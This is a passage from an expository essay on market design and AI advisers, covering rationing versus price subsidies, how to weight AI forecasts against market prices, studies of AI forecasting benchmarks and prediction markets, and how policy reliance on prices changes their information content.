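A planner may have a stronger case for rationing when some sellers are much poorer than others, because the poorest are often willing to accept the lowest price. The published paper's supplement explains why their need has to be large. If the planner raises the price to sellers by one dollar without buying more, the higher price attracts new sellers, who take some of the sales from people who would gladly have sold at the old price. This wastes half of the benefit, leaving the poorest sellers with only 50 cents for each dollar the planner spends. Rationing can therefore be worthwhile only if a dollar matters more than twice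 as much to them as to the average seller.

Rationing buyers can make sense only if they are similarly unequal. Even then, a single capped price with a lottery is never the best design in the model. Some buyers must be able to pay a higher price for a guaranteed purchase, and their payments help finance a lower price for those who accept the lottery. This is a fairly strong argument against a plain price cap, even for a planner who cares a lot about the poor.

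Dworczak adds in *Inequality and Market Design* (2024) that rationing is justified only if willingness to pay also reveals who is poor. This is most likely for expensive basic needs such as housing and health care. If people offer different amounts mainly because their tastes differ, rationing is a mistake no matter how much inequality there is.

If inequality is too small to justify rationing, Dworczak recommends a price with a tax or subsidy. Suppose a good costs 40 dollars to make, and people's willingness to pay is spread evenly from 0 to 100 dollars. If a dollar matters 20% less to buyers than to the average person, the best price is 50 dollars, and the planner divides the revenue from the 10-dollar tax among everyone. If a dollar matters 20% more to buyers, the best price is 25 dollars, which requires a 15-dollar subsidy. So the best price usually differs from the cost even when rationing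 isn't justified.

The threshold of two may rule out rationing fairly often. The 2018 draft cites an estimate by the economist Nathaniel Hendren that a gain to the poor should count for up to twice as much as a gain to the rich, after allowing for how taxes distort behaviour. If so, a gain to the poor counts for less than twice as much as a gain to the average person, which is below the threshold. A planner could still choose larger weights on moral grounds, but would then have to explain why it should help the poor through this market rather than through taxes.

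### Why not leave it to the income tax?

Many economists would say governments should leave prices alone and help the poor through the income tax. A 1976 theorem by Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz supports them when people differ only in how much they can earn and how hard they work does not affect which goods they prefer. Under those conditions, rich people buy more health care only because they are rich, so taxing their income is a more direct remedy than interfering with the price.

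*Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to people with different tastes. The income tax is still enough if tastes don't affect how much an extra dollar is worth to someone or how much the planner cares about that person, and are unrelated to earning ability. If any of these three conditions fails, changing prices can help.

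Illness breaks the first condition. Two people may earn the same low wage, but the one who needs a lot of treatment has less left for food, so an extra dollar is worth more to her. An income tax treats them the same, but a subsidy on basic care helps her more because she uses more of it. In the model, the best policy subsidises small amounts of such a good and taxes large amounts. A small subsidy causes very little waste because the first extra treatments it encourages are worth almost what they cost. A government could also provide the basic amount directly and tax anything people buy beyond that.

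These results come from a simplified model with two levels of earning ability, in which the less able earn nothing. They are therefore better evidence that a subsidy can help than of how large it should be. Doligalski and colleagues also cite several papers showing that taxes on pollution need similar changes. In the river example, the best tax might differ from 20 dollars a kilogram if the metal's buyers were unusually poor.

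All these calculations need a judgement about how much a dollar matters to different people, and prices and sales records can't provide it. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, stress that the planner chooses how much weight each person gets, and that a system can contain such a choice without anyone noticing. In their example, a school trains a model to predict which students will pass an exam if they receive extra help. Giving help to the students most likely to pass maximises the number of passes, but it treats every pass as equally valuable, even though some students may benefit far more from passing than others.

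An adviser that recommends whatever maximises surplus is making the same kind of choice, because it counts a dollar equally whoever has it. Deferring to the price therefore still involves a judgement about weights. But when a government sets the weights openly, landlords, tenants, mines and hospitals can lobby over them, and each will have evidence that its own dollars should count for more.

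## Do AI forecasts add information to market prices?

A forecast cannot settle whose dollars should count for more. But on questions of fact, such as what a metal will sell for in six months, an adviser can compare its record with the market's. Even if the market has the better record, the adviser's estimate can still improve the market's, as long as the two make different errors.

### How much weight should the model get?

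Suppose a metal for delivery in six months trades at $100 a kilogram, while the adviser's model forecasts $110. In the past, the standard error, or typical miss, has been $5 for the market price and $10 for the model's forecast. Neither has tended to be too high or too low.

If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the best estimate weights the price and the model in proportion to one divided by their squared standard errors, which is 1/25 for the price and 1/100 for the model. The price therefore gets a weight of 0.8 and the model 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 110, or 102 dollars, with a standard error of about 4.5 dollars, compared with 5 dollars for the price alone.

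The answer changes if the price and the model tend to miss in the same direction. Let *p* and *m* be the standard errors of the price and the model, and let *r* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always move together. The best weight on the price is then

(*m*² − *rpm*) / (*p*² + *m*² − 2*rpm*).

With a correlation of 0.5, the top and bottom of this fraction both equal 75, so the price gets all the weight. At that correlation, the model's error is on average the price's error plus some unrelated noise, so mixing the model's forecast with the price would only add that noise.

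| Model's standard error | Correlation with the price's errors | Weight on the model | Best estimate | Its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0 | 20% | $102.00 | $4.47 |
| $10 | 0.25 | 12.5% | $101.25 | $4.84 |
| $10 | 0.5 | 0% | $100.00 | $5.00 |
| $20 | 0 | 6% | $100.59 | $4.85 |

The model in the last row typically misses by 20 dollars, but it is more useful than a model that misses by 10 dollars and shares half its errors with the market in this sense. An adviser therefore needs to know both how accurate its model is and how much the model's errors differ from the market's.

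Above a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives the 10-dollar model a negative weight. At 0.8, the best estimate is about 97 dollars, below both the market price and the model's forecast. Such a model exaggerates the market's errors, so it is most likely to be above the price when the price is too high. An adviser would have to be very sure of the correlation before acting on this estimate.

Bates and Granger published this approach to combining forecasts in 1969. The algebra is easy, but estimating the errors and their correlation requires many past cases with known outcomes.

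### A forecaster that trails the market and still helps

Prediction markets allow a direct comparison between AI forecasts and market prices. A typical contract pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents suggests that traders put the chance at about 30%. Once the outcome is known, anyone can score both the price and a rival forecast with the Brier score, the average squared error, where lower is better. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens has an error of 0.3 and scores 0.09. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

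In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built at a lab of the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten AI agents research each question separately, choosing each news search based on the results of the last, and then each gives a probability. A supervisor agent looks for points on which the ten disagree, such as how often similar events have happened, and runs more searches to resolve them. The supervisor's revised forecast replaces the simple average of the ten probabilities only if the supervisor reports high confidence in the change.

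The last step corrects language models' tendency to give forecasts too close to 50%. The system multiplies the logarithm of the odds by the square root of 3, a form of Platt scaling. This moves a forecast of 60% to about 67%, and one of 85% to about 95%.

Alur and colleagues compared the system with market prices on two sets of questions. The first had 76 market questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark of AI forecasting. The second, harder set had 1,610 questions about politics, economics and AI, drawn from 322 fairly actively traded contracts at five dates each. They then calculated which mix of price and forecast would have had the lowest Brier score.

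| | ForecastBench market questions | Busier markets |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.097 | 0.111 |
| AIA Forecaster | 0.075 | 0.126 |
| Combination of the two | 0.079 | 0.106 |
| Weight on AIA Forecaster | 0.87 | 0.33 |

In the busier markets, the system was less accurate than the price but still had a third of the weight in the best combined forecast, with a plausible range of 0.12 to 0.47. If traders put an event at 60% and the system put it at 90%, the combined forecast would be about 70%. Combining the two gave a modest improvement of roughly 5% over the price alone.

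Under the weighting formula, these scores imply a correlation of about 0.8 between the system's errors and the market's. Much of this correlation is unavoidable, since both are badly wrong whenever something happens that everyone considered unlikely. The formula would have given the system no weight if the correlation had been about 0.94.

On the ForecastBench questions, the system beat the price, and adding the price made its forecasts slightly worse. Those prices were probably weaker to begin with, because they come from four forecasting platforms, some of which do not use real money and so give people little financial incentive to correct a wrong price.

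The system's advantage depended heavily on its searches. On the ForecastBench market questions, a language model that saw the price but could not search scored 0.103, worse than the 0.096 it would have scored by repeating the price. A model that searched without seeing the price scored 0.085, and one that had both the price and search scored 0.075. The model without search had little to add to the price because it had no news that traders lacked.

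When a forecasting system is tested on past events, its searches may turn up the answer. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of their search results leaked later information, and that even under pessimistic assumptions the leaks changed the score by less than 1%. They also ran the system on contracts that were still open in August 2025. On the 64 that closed within days, it scored 0.100 against the market's 0.111, but that is too few contracts to show which was better.

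### The score for copying the price

ForecastBench also compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptionally good forecasting record. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, the first named system to do so. The institute, which runs the benchmark, cautioned that it had last collected superforecasts in 2024 and that the uncertainty ranges overlapped a lot.

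In *Not So Fast* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected that the institute was comparing improving models with forecasts that people had made largely alone in July 2024, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts. Its objection that models may be copying market prices matters more here. ForecastBench shows its forecasters a recent market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

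A model can score well on market questions just by repeating the price, so *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates what that strategy would score on ForecastBench. The benchmark's index gives perfect forecasts 100 and gives 50 for answering 50% every time. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.93. Most of the baseline models' apparent skill therefore came from the price, and their adjustments made their forecasts less accurate than the price alone.

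Dominus then compared each of 527 entries with the market. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse than the price, and none scored significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast scored significantly better, but luck alone would have produced about two such results among 527 entries. Luck is a less convincing explanation for these two, though, because other people had singled them out before Dominus ran the tests.

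Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price that forecasters saw, but the test seems to have been harder. ForecastBench's adjusted scores use the price on the day forecasts are due, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompt. Still, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than copying the older price.

An entry that is less accurate than the price may still add information to it, as the AIA Forecaster did in the busier markets. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) tests this. It fits a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price, adds an AI forecast, and measures how much more probability the model then assigns to the actual outcomes. The test covers about 371,000 forecasts from 25 ForecastBench rounds between 2024 and 2026.

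Adding the AI forecast raised that probability by only about 0.1% on average, for example from 60% to 60.06%. Newer models did not produce a larger gain. On the same measure, adding superforecasters' forecasts raised it by about 9%, or from 60% to roughly 66%. Vaticinus Research develops forecasting systems, but this result is more favorable to superforecasters than to any AI product.

The figure for superforecasters is much less certain, because it comes from a single round with 56 market questions. Their lead over the AI models on those questions could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to twice the estimate. The figure for AI mostly describes standard models with fairly simple prompts. Outside teams that entered systems with research tools did somewhat better, though nearly all of their advantage disappears without their best round. The AIA Forecaster's third of the weight is consistent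 with research helping more than a newer model does, but the evidence for that is still thin.

An AI system can copy the market even when the price isn't in its prompt. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, in which an AI system performed as well as the market. According to its explanation for one of its 2026 forecasts, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers. A forecast like that deserves almost no weight beside the price, however accurate it is, because the adviser would be counting the same information twice.

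Good Judgment adds that its own forecasters have beaten the market on such decisions. In September 2025, for instance, they stayed at 100% for a rate cut while the market was in the low nineties. The cut came, but this is weak evidence of an advantage, because a 92% forecast would have had a squared error of only 0.0064, and we can't tell much from one correct prediction about whether 100% was justified.

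### Level with the best people, but not necessarily with prices

AI forecasters improved quickly in 2026. In a spring update, *FutureEval* (2026), from the forecasting platform Metaculus, still reported that the platform's professional forecasters had led the bots by a large margin in every season. Metaculus's tournaments use questions whose answers are not yet known, so the answers cannot leak to the bots.

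Wilson (2026) reported on 1 December, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, that a team of ten Metaculus professionals had outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. One point means giving about 1% more probability to what happened. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

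The Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, shows a similar change. People took the top two places in the spring, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) counted five AI agents in the top ten of the summer contest by late August, and AI systems finished first and second in September. De Neufville works with Preseen, which sells AI forecasts and whose system came third in the spring.

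These contests compare bots with people rather than with market prices. Two equally accurate forecasters can deserve very different weights when their forecasts are combined with a price, if one mostly follows the market and the other uses research that traders have missed. A bot that ties with a professional may therefore add much less information to the price than the professional does.

Asking many bots does not guarantee independent errors either. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points, a much larger margin than for the team of ten. Weak members presumably explain much of that gap, but even good models tend to fail on the same questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models, without search, on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On events after the models' training, their squared errors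 had an average correlation of 0.62.

In the metal example, suppose the adviser consults ten models, each with a standard error of 10 dollars and an error unrelated to the price's error. If the models' errors are also unrelated to one another, their average has a standard error of about 3 dollars and should get 71% of the weight. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6 with one another, the average has a standard error of 8 dollars and should get 28%, only 8 percentage points more than one model alone.

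### Where models do better than prices

Averages over thousands of questions can hide the cases in which a model's forecast is useful. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) looked for such cases on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange. They had ten models forecast the outcomes of 150 contracts at five points between opening and closing, without showing the models the market price.

A skill score of 0 means a model is as accurate as the market price, and 0.2 means its squared error is 20% lower. With web search, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.17 just after contracts opened but −0.83 just before they closed. It scored 0.30 when the price was within ten percentage points of 50%, and −0.69 when the price was below 10% or above 90%. One likely reason for the early advantage is that early prices reflect only a few trades, so they miss some public information that a model can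 find.

The very negative scores exaggerate how bad the forecasts are. If an event really has a 97% chance of happening and the market price matches it, a forecast of 83% gets a skill score of about −0.7. That forecast is on the right side of 50% and would mislead few people, but it scores badly because the market's error is so small that even a little extra error is large by comparison.

The difference matters more when the model and the price are far apart. When Claude differed by more than 20 points from a price near 50%, it did better than the price in 81% of 68 cases. When it differed by that much from a price close to 0% or 100%, it did better in only 20% of 81 cases. An adviser that followed its model when the price was near 50% and the market when the price was close to 0% or 100% would have done well in these cases.

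Lee and colleagues chose those groupings after the fact and give no margins of error, so the rule still needs a test on new questions. Half of their contracts had less than about $35,000 in trades, and prices in busier markets may be harder to beat. But Dominus found the same pattern in 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts, where the average entry did best relative to the market when the market was least certain.

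The results also varied by subject. Claude beat the price on sports and economic data, but all ten models did worse than the price on politics and financial markets. The financial result should concern an adviser on metals, since commodity prices are more like financial-market contracts than football results.

Newer models have done better. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 sets of AI forecasts with Kalshi prices. Five sets were significantly more accurate than the market, and 13 were significantly less accurate. The five came from four models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Luck would rarely produce five such successes out of 18, although the sets are not independent if they cover many of the same events. One author works for Kalshi, which benefits when people want to trade in its markets.

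In two of the paper's cases, a model used information that traders missed. In April 2026, a Kalshi contract asked whether the American president would sign any executive orders between the 19th and the 25th. A recent order on medical treatments was widely reported in the news, and traders put the chance at 66%. Gemini 3 lowered its forecast to 31% because the president had signed that order on the 18th, a day too early to count. He signed no executive orders that week.

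The other contract was on whether the American oil reserve would be above 415 million barrels on 1 April. The reserve held 415.44 million, and the government had announced a release of 172 million. Gemini 3 worked out that the official report used a count taken at seven on a Friday morning, before the oil would start to leave. The team's trading program bought the contract at 12 cents, and it was worth 87 cents the next day, after the report came out.

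In both cases the facts were public but scattered, and the model put them together. Gu and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate their method, so the examples don't show how often the model does this. The oil case also has little to do with scarcity. Traders were right that the reserve was about to shrink, and a government that wanted to know how much oil it would have in June would have learned nothing from the model's correction.

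A model can also find prices that contradict each other. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and contracts that pay a dollar if their candidate wins cost 50, 30 and 15 cents. Anyone who buys all three pays 95 cents and receives a dollar, whoever wins. At least one of the prices must be too low. A program can detect this from the prices alone, but it would need other information to identify which one.

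Forecasts that differ greatly from the price deserve particular suspicion. In another of Gu and colleagues' data sets, when the models differed from the price by 50 percentage points or more, they were right at most about a third of the time, and usually far less often. Betting on these forecasts still made money overall in some cases, because the rare wins paid so well.

Profit is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is more accurate than the market. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, its contract costs 50 cents, and a model's forecast is 90%. The model is off by 30 points and the market by 10, but anyone who follows the model pays 50 cents for a contract worth 60. The model is right that the price is too low but greatly overestimates the gap. An adviser that gave the forecast a quarter of the weight and the price the rest would get exactly 60%, while one that replaced the price with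 the forecast would be less accurate than the market.

Combining a model's forecast with the market's probability can also help where models do badly on their own. Gu and colleagues excluded contracts on whether a speaker will say a particular word from their trading program, because language models forecast these poorly. But *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) found that mixing the two improved predictions on these contracts. Starting from the market's probability helped most when it was in the middle of the range.

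Sometimes it is the price that adds information to the models. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) compares Kalshi's temperature contracts with public forecasts. Traders can read every one of those forecasts before they bet, so the price should already contain what the weather models know, plus anything the traders have worked out for themselves. If an adviser mixed the price with one of the same public forecasts, it would mostly be counting that forecast twice. (What happens when many traders follow the same adviser is a separate problem.)

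Prices are also much more accurate on some topics than on others. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) reports that Polymarket prices one day ahead were right about all 51 central bank decisions but only 56% of geopolitical events. About an eighth of the information in the prices concerned when an event would happen, and the rest concerned whether it would happen at all. An adviser planning around a possible export ban might therefore take a high price as a sign that the ban is coming, but not that it will come this week. It is unclear whether an AI model could predict when events will happen, since no group of traders had managed to do so.

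### No event reveals the right price of steel

Prediction markets allow all these comparisons because an event settles each contract. No event reveals the correct price of bread or steel. Suppose steel sells for 800 dollars a tonne, and an adviser tells a ministry it should cost 700. If the price falls to 700 within six months, the adviser may have predicted it well, but the fall does not prove that 800 was wrong at the time, since a new mill may have opened. If the price stays at 800, the adviser can still say the market is wrong.

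Judging the adviser by how closely it matches the market would be no better. Alur and colleagues did something similar with 1,750 open contracts, which had no outcomes yet. Their system's average squared distance from the price was 0.052 with search and 0.091 without, which they reasonably took as a sign that search helps. But a program that copied the price would have scored zero, the best possible result, and one that correctly spotted a mistake in the price would have scored worse for it.

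An adviser can partly solve this problem by turning its disagreement with the market into forecasts that can be checked later. If its analysis suggests that traders have overreacted to a mine closure, it can forecast whether the mine will reopen by March, whether warehouse stocks will fall below a certain level, and whether the metal will cost more than 120 dollars in six months. A good record on many such forecasts would justify giving its model some weight on future scarcity, but it would not show that the model can identify which buyers need the metal most or estimate how much the mine harms the river.

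Governments also need to know what would happen if they acted. A ministry might ask whether metal would be cheaper in two years if it paid for a smelter. In November, Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but he treats conditional questions like this one as unsolved. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Companies such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen already sell conditional forecasts.

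Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Governments tend to build smelters when they expect a shortage, so metal may well be expensive in the years after one opens, even if the smelter made it cheaper than it would otherwise have been. Measuring the smelter's effect would require seeing the same country without it, which is impossible. Alexander reports that the institute is testing AI on this kind of question with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and watch what happens.

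## What happens to prices when advisers rely on them?

Traders know that governments watch prices, and they try to guess what a government will do next. The price then partly reflects their guesses about the action the adviser is about to recommend, which can make it harder to interpret. Comparing an adviser's forecasts with market prices leaves out this effect because it treats the price as something the adviser only observes.

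### Two banks at the same price

Suppose a regulator wants to rescue any bank whose shares would otherwise be worth less than 50 dollars, and a rescue adds 20 dollars a share. Traders know what each bank is worth, but the regulator doesn't. A bank worth 40 dollars a share will be worth 60 after a rescue, so traders who expect one pay 60 now. A bank worth 60 needs no rescue, and it also trades at 60.

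| Value per share without a rescue | Does the regulator want to rescue it? | Price if traders expect this |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | Yes | $40 |
| $40 | Yes | $60 |
| $60 | No | $60 |
| $80 | No | $80 |

A price below 50 dollars means the bank is very weak, and a price of 70 or more means it is sound. A price in between doesn't show whether the bank needs help.

*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) shows that the regulator can still learn from the price if its own information is accurate enough. Suppose its inspectors' estimates are always within 10 dollars of the truth. The price is 60, so the bank is worth either 40 or 60. If the inspectors estimate 47, the true value lies between 37 and 57, so it must be 40. But if the inspectors can be wrong by 15 dollars, an estimate of 47 fits both values. The two possible values differ by the gain from a rescue, so the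 inspectors have to be accurate to within half that gain.

With worse information, no price is consistent with how the regulator would respond to it. Suppose the regulator has no inspectors and sees two banks priced at 60 dollars. It has to treat them alike, so any chance of a rescue adds the same amount to both, and the bank worth 60 without a rescue is still worth 20 dollars more than the other. Traders would therefore price them differently. But then the regulator could tell them apart and would rescue only the weaker one, making both worth 60 again. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown of trade, in which dealers stop quoting prices for some banks because they would lose money.

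Even inspectors who are just accurate enough may not prevent mistakes. If traders expect the regulator to rescue some banks worth slightly more than 50 dollars, those banks' shares rise to the price of slightly weaker banks' shares. The inspectors can't always tell such similar banks apart, so the regulator rescues some that don't need it, as traders expected. In the model, a regulator that watches bond prices instead can make the opposite mistake and rescue too few.

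The difficulty arises because the regulator's action raises the value of the banks in trouble. If the regulator instead closed weak banks, costing shareholders 20 dollars a share, the bank worth 40 would trade at 20 and the bank worth 60 at 60, so the regulator could easily tell from the price which bank was weak.

There is some evidence that investors anticipate help. Bond and colleagues cite research by DeYoung and colleagues, who found that the price of a weaker bank's debt rose after supervisors gave the bank an unexpectedly poor rating. A poor rating is bad news about the bank, but it also makes supervisors more likely to step in.

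The traders in the model know exactly what each bank is worth, so the regulator needs inspectors only to work out how much of the price reflects the bank's health and how much reflects the expected rescue. An adviser on metals could face the same problem. If traders expect a government to sell from its reserve whenever a mine closes, the price may hardly move after a closure. An adviser that took the steady price to mean there was no shortage might recommend keeping the reserve, even though the price was steady because traders expected the government to sell.

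### How to make the price informative again

Bond and colleagues consider several remedies. A regulator that watches both share and bond prices can avoid the mistaken rescues and the mistaken refusals, because each kind of mistake is inconsistent with one of the two prices. Publishing the inspectors' estimate before trading starts also helps, although banks might then give inspectors less access. Neither remedy works if the inspectors' estimates are too poor.

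The regulator can use a market on the rescue itself to work out how healthy the bank is, however little it already knows. Suppose traders can buy a contract that pays one dollar if the regulator rescues the bank. The shares cost 60 dollars whether the bank is worth 40 or 60, but the contract costs one dollar in the first case and nothing in the second. The regulator can therefore subtract the expected value of the rescue from the share price to find what the bank is worth without it. This works only if outsiders can verify the rescue and enough people are willing to trade the contract.

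The regulator could also promise to follow a fixed rule based on the price, but a simple cutoff fails. Suppose it promises to rescue any bank that trades below 50 dollars, and a bank is worth 40 dollars without a rescue and 60 with one. The bank can't trade at 40, because it would then get a rescue and be worth 60. It can't trade at 60 either, because it would then get no rescue and be worth 40.

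A gradual rule would work better. Suppose the chance of a rescue is 100% at prices up to 50 dollars and falls steadily to zero at 70. The bank worth 40 then trades at 55 with a 75% chance of a rescue, and the bank worth 60 trades at 65 with a 25% chance. The regulator can tell the two apart, but to keep its promise it must leave a quarter of the weak banks without help and rescue a quarter of the sound ones. Bond and colleagues prove that any such rule departs from the regulator's preferred action over a range of bank values at least as wide as the gain from a rescue.

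Central banks face a version of this problem. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, consider a central bank that bases its policy on private forecasts of inflation, including those implied by asset prices. If the bank wants 2% inflation and forecasters fully expect it to succeed, they will forecast 2% whether an oil shock is pushing inflation up or a slump is pushing it down. The forecasts then no longer show the bank whether to raise or cut interest rates. Bernanke and Woodford conclude that private forecasts may be useful but that a central bank must ultimately rely on its own explicit model of the economy.

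Noise in the market can sometimes encourage informed traders to keep trading. Siemroth (2018), in *The informational content of prices when policy makers react to financial markets*, shows that when some people trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash, the price no longer reveals everything informed traders know, so they can still profit from their knowledge. He also finds that using market information tends to work better for policies that have less effect on the asset's value. By that reasoning, the manufacturer deciding whether to retool its factory can use the metal price without much worry, since no trader cares what it decides. Congo's mining ministry has more reason to worry about using the cobalt price, because its policies affect cobalt's value.

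### Will traders still bother?

Bond, Goldstein and Prescott assume that the price reflects whatever traders know. *Government intervention and information aggregation by prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2011) instead examines how much money traders will risk on what they know. It finds that a government can discourage them from trading on their information by relying more on prices when it helps struggling firms.

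Suppose a trader learns that a bank is worth 10 dollars a share more than its price. The government helps weak banks and taxes strong ones, offsetting half of any strength or weakness it discovers. If accurate inspectors tell it about the bank's strength, it takes back 5 dollars a share and the trader earns only 5. It also halves her loss if the bank turns out weaker than she thought. Halving every gain and loss cuts the variance of her profit to a quarter. Traders in the model buy in proportion to expected profit divided by variance, so she buys twice as many shares, and the price reflects more of what she knows.

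If the government looks only at the price, it doesn't react to anything the price has missed. An informed trader then bears all of that risk, so she buys fewer shares and has less influence on the price. A government that fires its inspectors because the price seems more informative than their reports may therefore reduce the amount of information in the price.

This affects how an adviser should use the weighting formula for combining a price with a model. The formula takes the price's past accuracy as given, but a government that follows the price more closely may make it less accurate. *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2015) concludes that a government should sometimes commit to limiting its reliance on market prices. The earlier version of the paper suggests that an official who trusts his own information too much could have the same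 effect as such a commitment.

The earlier version also complicates the advice about disclosure. Publishing the inspectors' findings reduces informed traders' advantage, so they trade less. Publishing the government's goals reduces uncertainty about what it will do, so they trade more. And if a government closes weak banks instead of helping them, relying on the price encourages trading. An adviser needs to know which kind of action its client has in mind before applying any of this.

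### Someone has to visit the mine

The most general argument against everybody deferring to prices dates from 1980, when Grossman and Stiglitz pointed out in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that prices cannot contain all available information if collecting it costs money.

Suppose it costs 5,000 dollars to visit the closed mine and find out when it will reopen. If the metal price instantly reflects whatever visitors learn, anyone can get the answer free by looking at the price, and a visitor can't earn back the cost of the trip, so nobody goes. But if nobody goes, the price contains no news from the mine and a single visitor could make a large profit, so neither situation can last.

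Grossman and Stiglitz resolve this by adding noise. If the price also moves when a firm sells metal to raise cash, other traders can't be sure what caused a price change, and the visitor has a chance to buy before the price reflects what she knows. More people visit the mine until the profit from a trip just covers its cost.

Let *V* be the variance of the metal's future value for someone who has paid for the research, and *P* the variance for someone who only reads the price. As long as some traders do the research and others don't,

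*P*/*V* = *e*^(2*ac*),

where *c* is the cost of the research and *a* measures how much traders dislike risk. Suppose a researcher typically misses by 10 dollars, so *V* is 100. If *ac* is 0.1, *P* is about 122 and the price reader typically misses by 11.05 dollars. If the research becomes half as expensive, the price reader's typical miss falls to 10.51 dollars.

The amount of noise doesn't appear in the formula for how informative the price is. More noise hides what researchers know, but it also makes research more profitable, which attracts more researchers until the price is as informative as before.

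AI could therefore make prices more informative by making research cheaper. An adviser that only copies the price adds no information to it, but it doesn't start a collapse, because the remaining researchers can earn more as fewer people do research. The paradox is a good argument against everyone deferring, but a weak one against any particular adviser doing so.

That protection depends on people being able to trade. Someone who discovers that the usual price of antimony is wrong may have no exchange where they can profit from knowing it, so too few people may check the price. Traders also need to disagree. In the model, trade nearly stops when almost everyone has the same information, which could happen if most traders consulted the same AI system.

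### When learning stops paying

Knowledge outside markets may not recover in the same way. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model of AI advice, which has no market prices, people gain less from learning as others learn less.

People in the model need both general knowledge and knowledge of their own situation. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants to fix her own software, but she may also post the solution on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers. Her post helps others much more than it helps her. If an AI system fixes the bug for her, she learns less and has nothing to post. General knowledge goes out of date, so it shrinks unless people keep adding to it. As it shrinks, people gain less from studying their own problems, which further discourages them from learning.

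Whether this ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1%. The critical value in the model is 4. When general knowledge is already scarce, halving the stock of it reduces the effort needed to maintain it to about a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, people's effort only halves, so they still do more than is needed and knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, their effort falls to an eighth and knowledge keeps shrinking.

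Below the critical value, better AI advice still reduces general knowledge but doesn't destroy it. In either case, people are best off with moderately accurate advice. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) derives a drastic policy from this, a temporary ban on AI agents that give personal recommendations, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy.

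Making advisers deliberately worse seems hard to justify when nobody has measured the elasticity. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) makes this objection and calls the remedy politically infeasible. It cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow as partial evidence for the theory. But a decline in posting doesn't show that people know less, and some of the missing posts may have repeated answers that an AI system can already give.

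The same paper criticises the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. This is a strong objection now that AI systems prove new theorems. However, Acemoglu and colleagues do extend their model to include AI-generated data, and in that version a collapse leaves some general knowledge in place.

The number of AI systems that pool what people learn may also matter. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model systems that gather people's beliefs and feed them back. In their model, replacing several specialised local systems with a single global one makes people worse informed about at least one subject.

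Markets could lose information in a similar way. A scrap dealer with a load of metal to sell might once have called six buyers, and each would have learned that it was for sale. If he instead asks an AI assistant what the load is worth and sells it to the first buyer who will pay that price, he saves an afternoon, but the other five buyers never hear from him. The assistant's next estimate will then be based on fewer offers.

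### Software that recommends the rent

An adviser can also help set the price that everyone else observes. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In an antitrust case, the Department of Justice alleged that the software used confidential data that competing landlords had shared and included features designed to limit rent cuts and align competitors' prices.

Suppose a building has 100 flats, and 95 tenants each pay 2,000 dollars a month, for a total of 190,000. If this landlord alone raises the rent to 2,100 dollars, ten tenants move to nearby buildings and the total falls to 178,500. If every landlord in the area raises the rent by the same amount, tenants have nowhere cheaper to go. Only three leave, and the total rises to 193,200. An adviser working for one landlord would recommend against the increase unless it expected the others to follow. An adviser working for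 all of them could recommend the increase to each, without the landlords ever speaking to each other.

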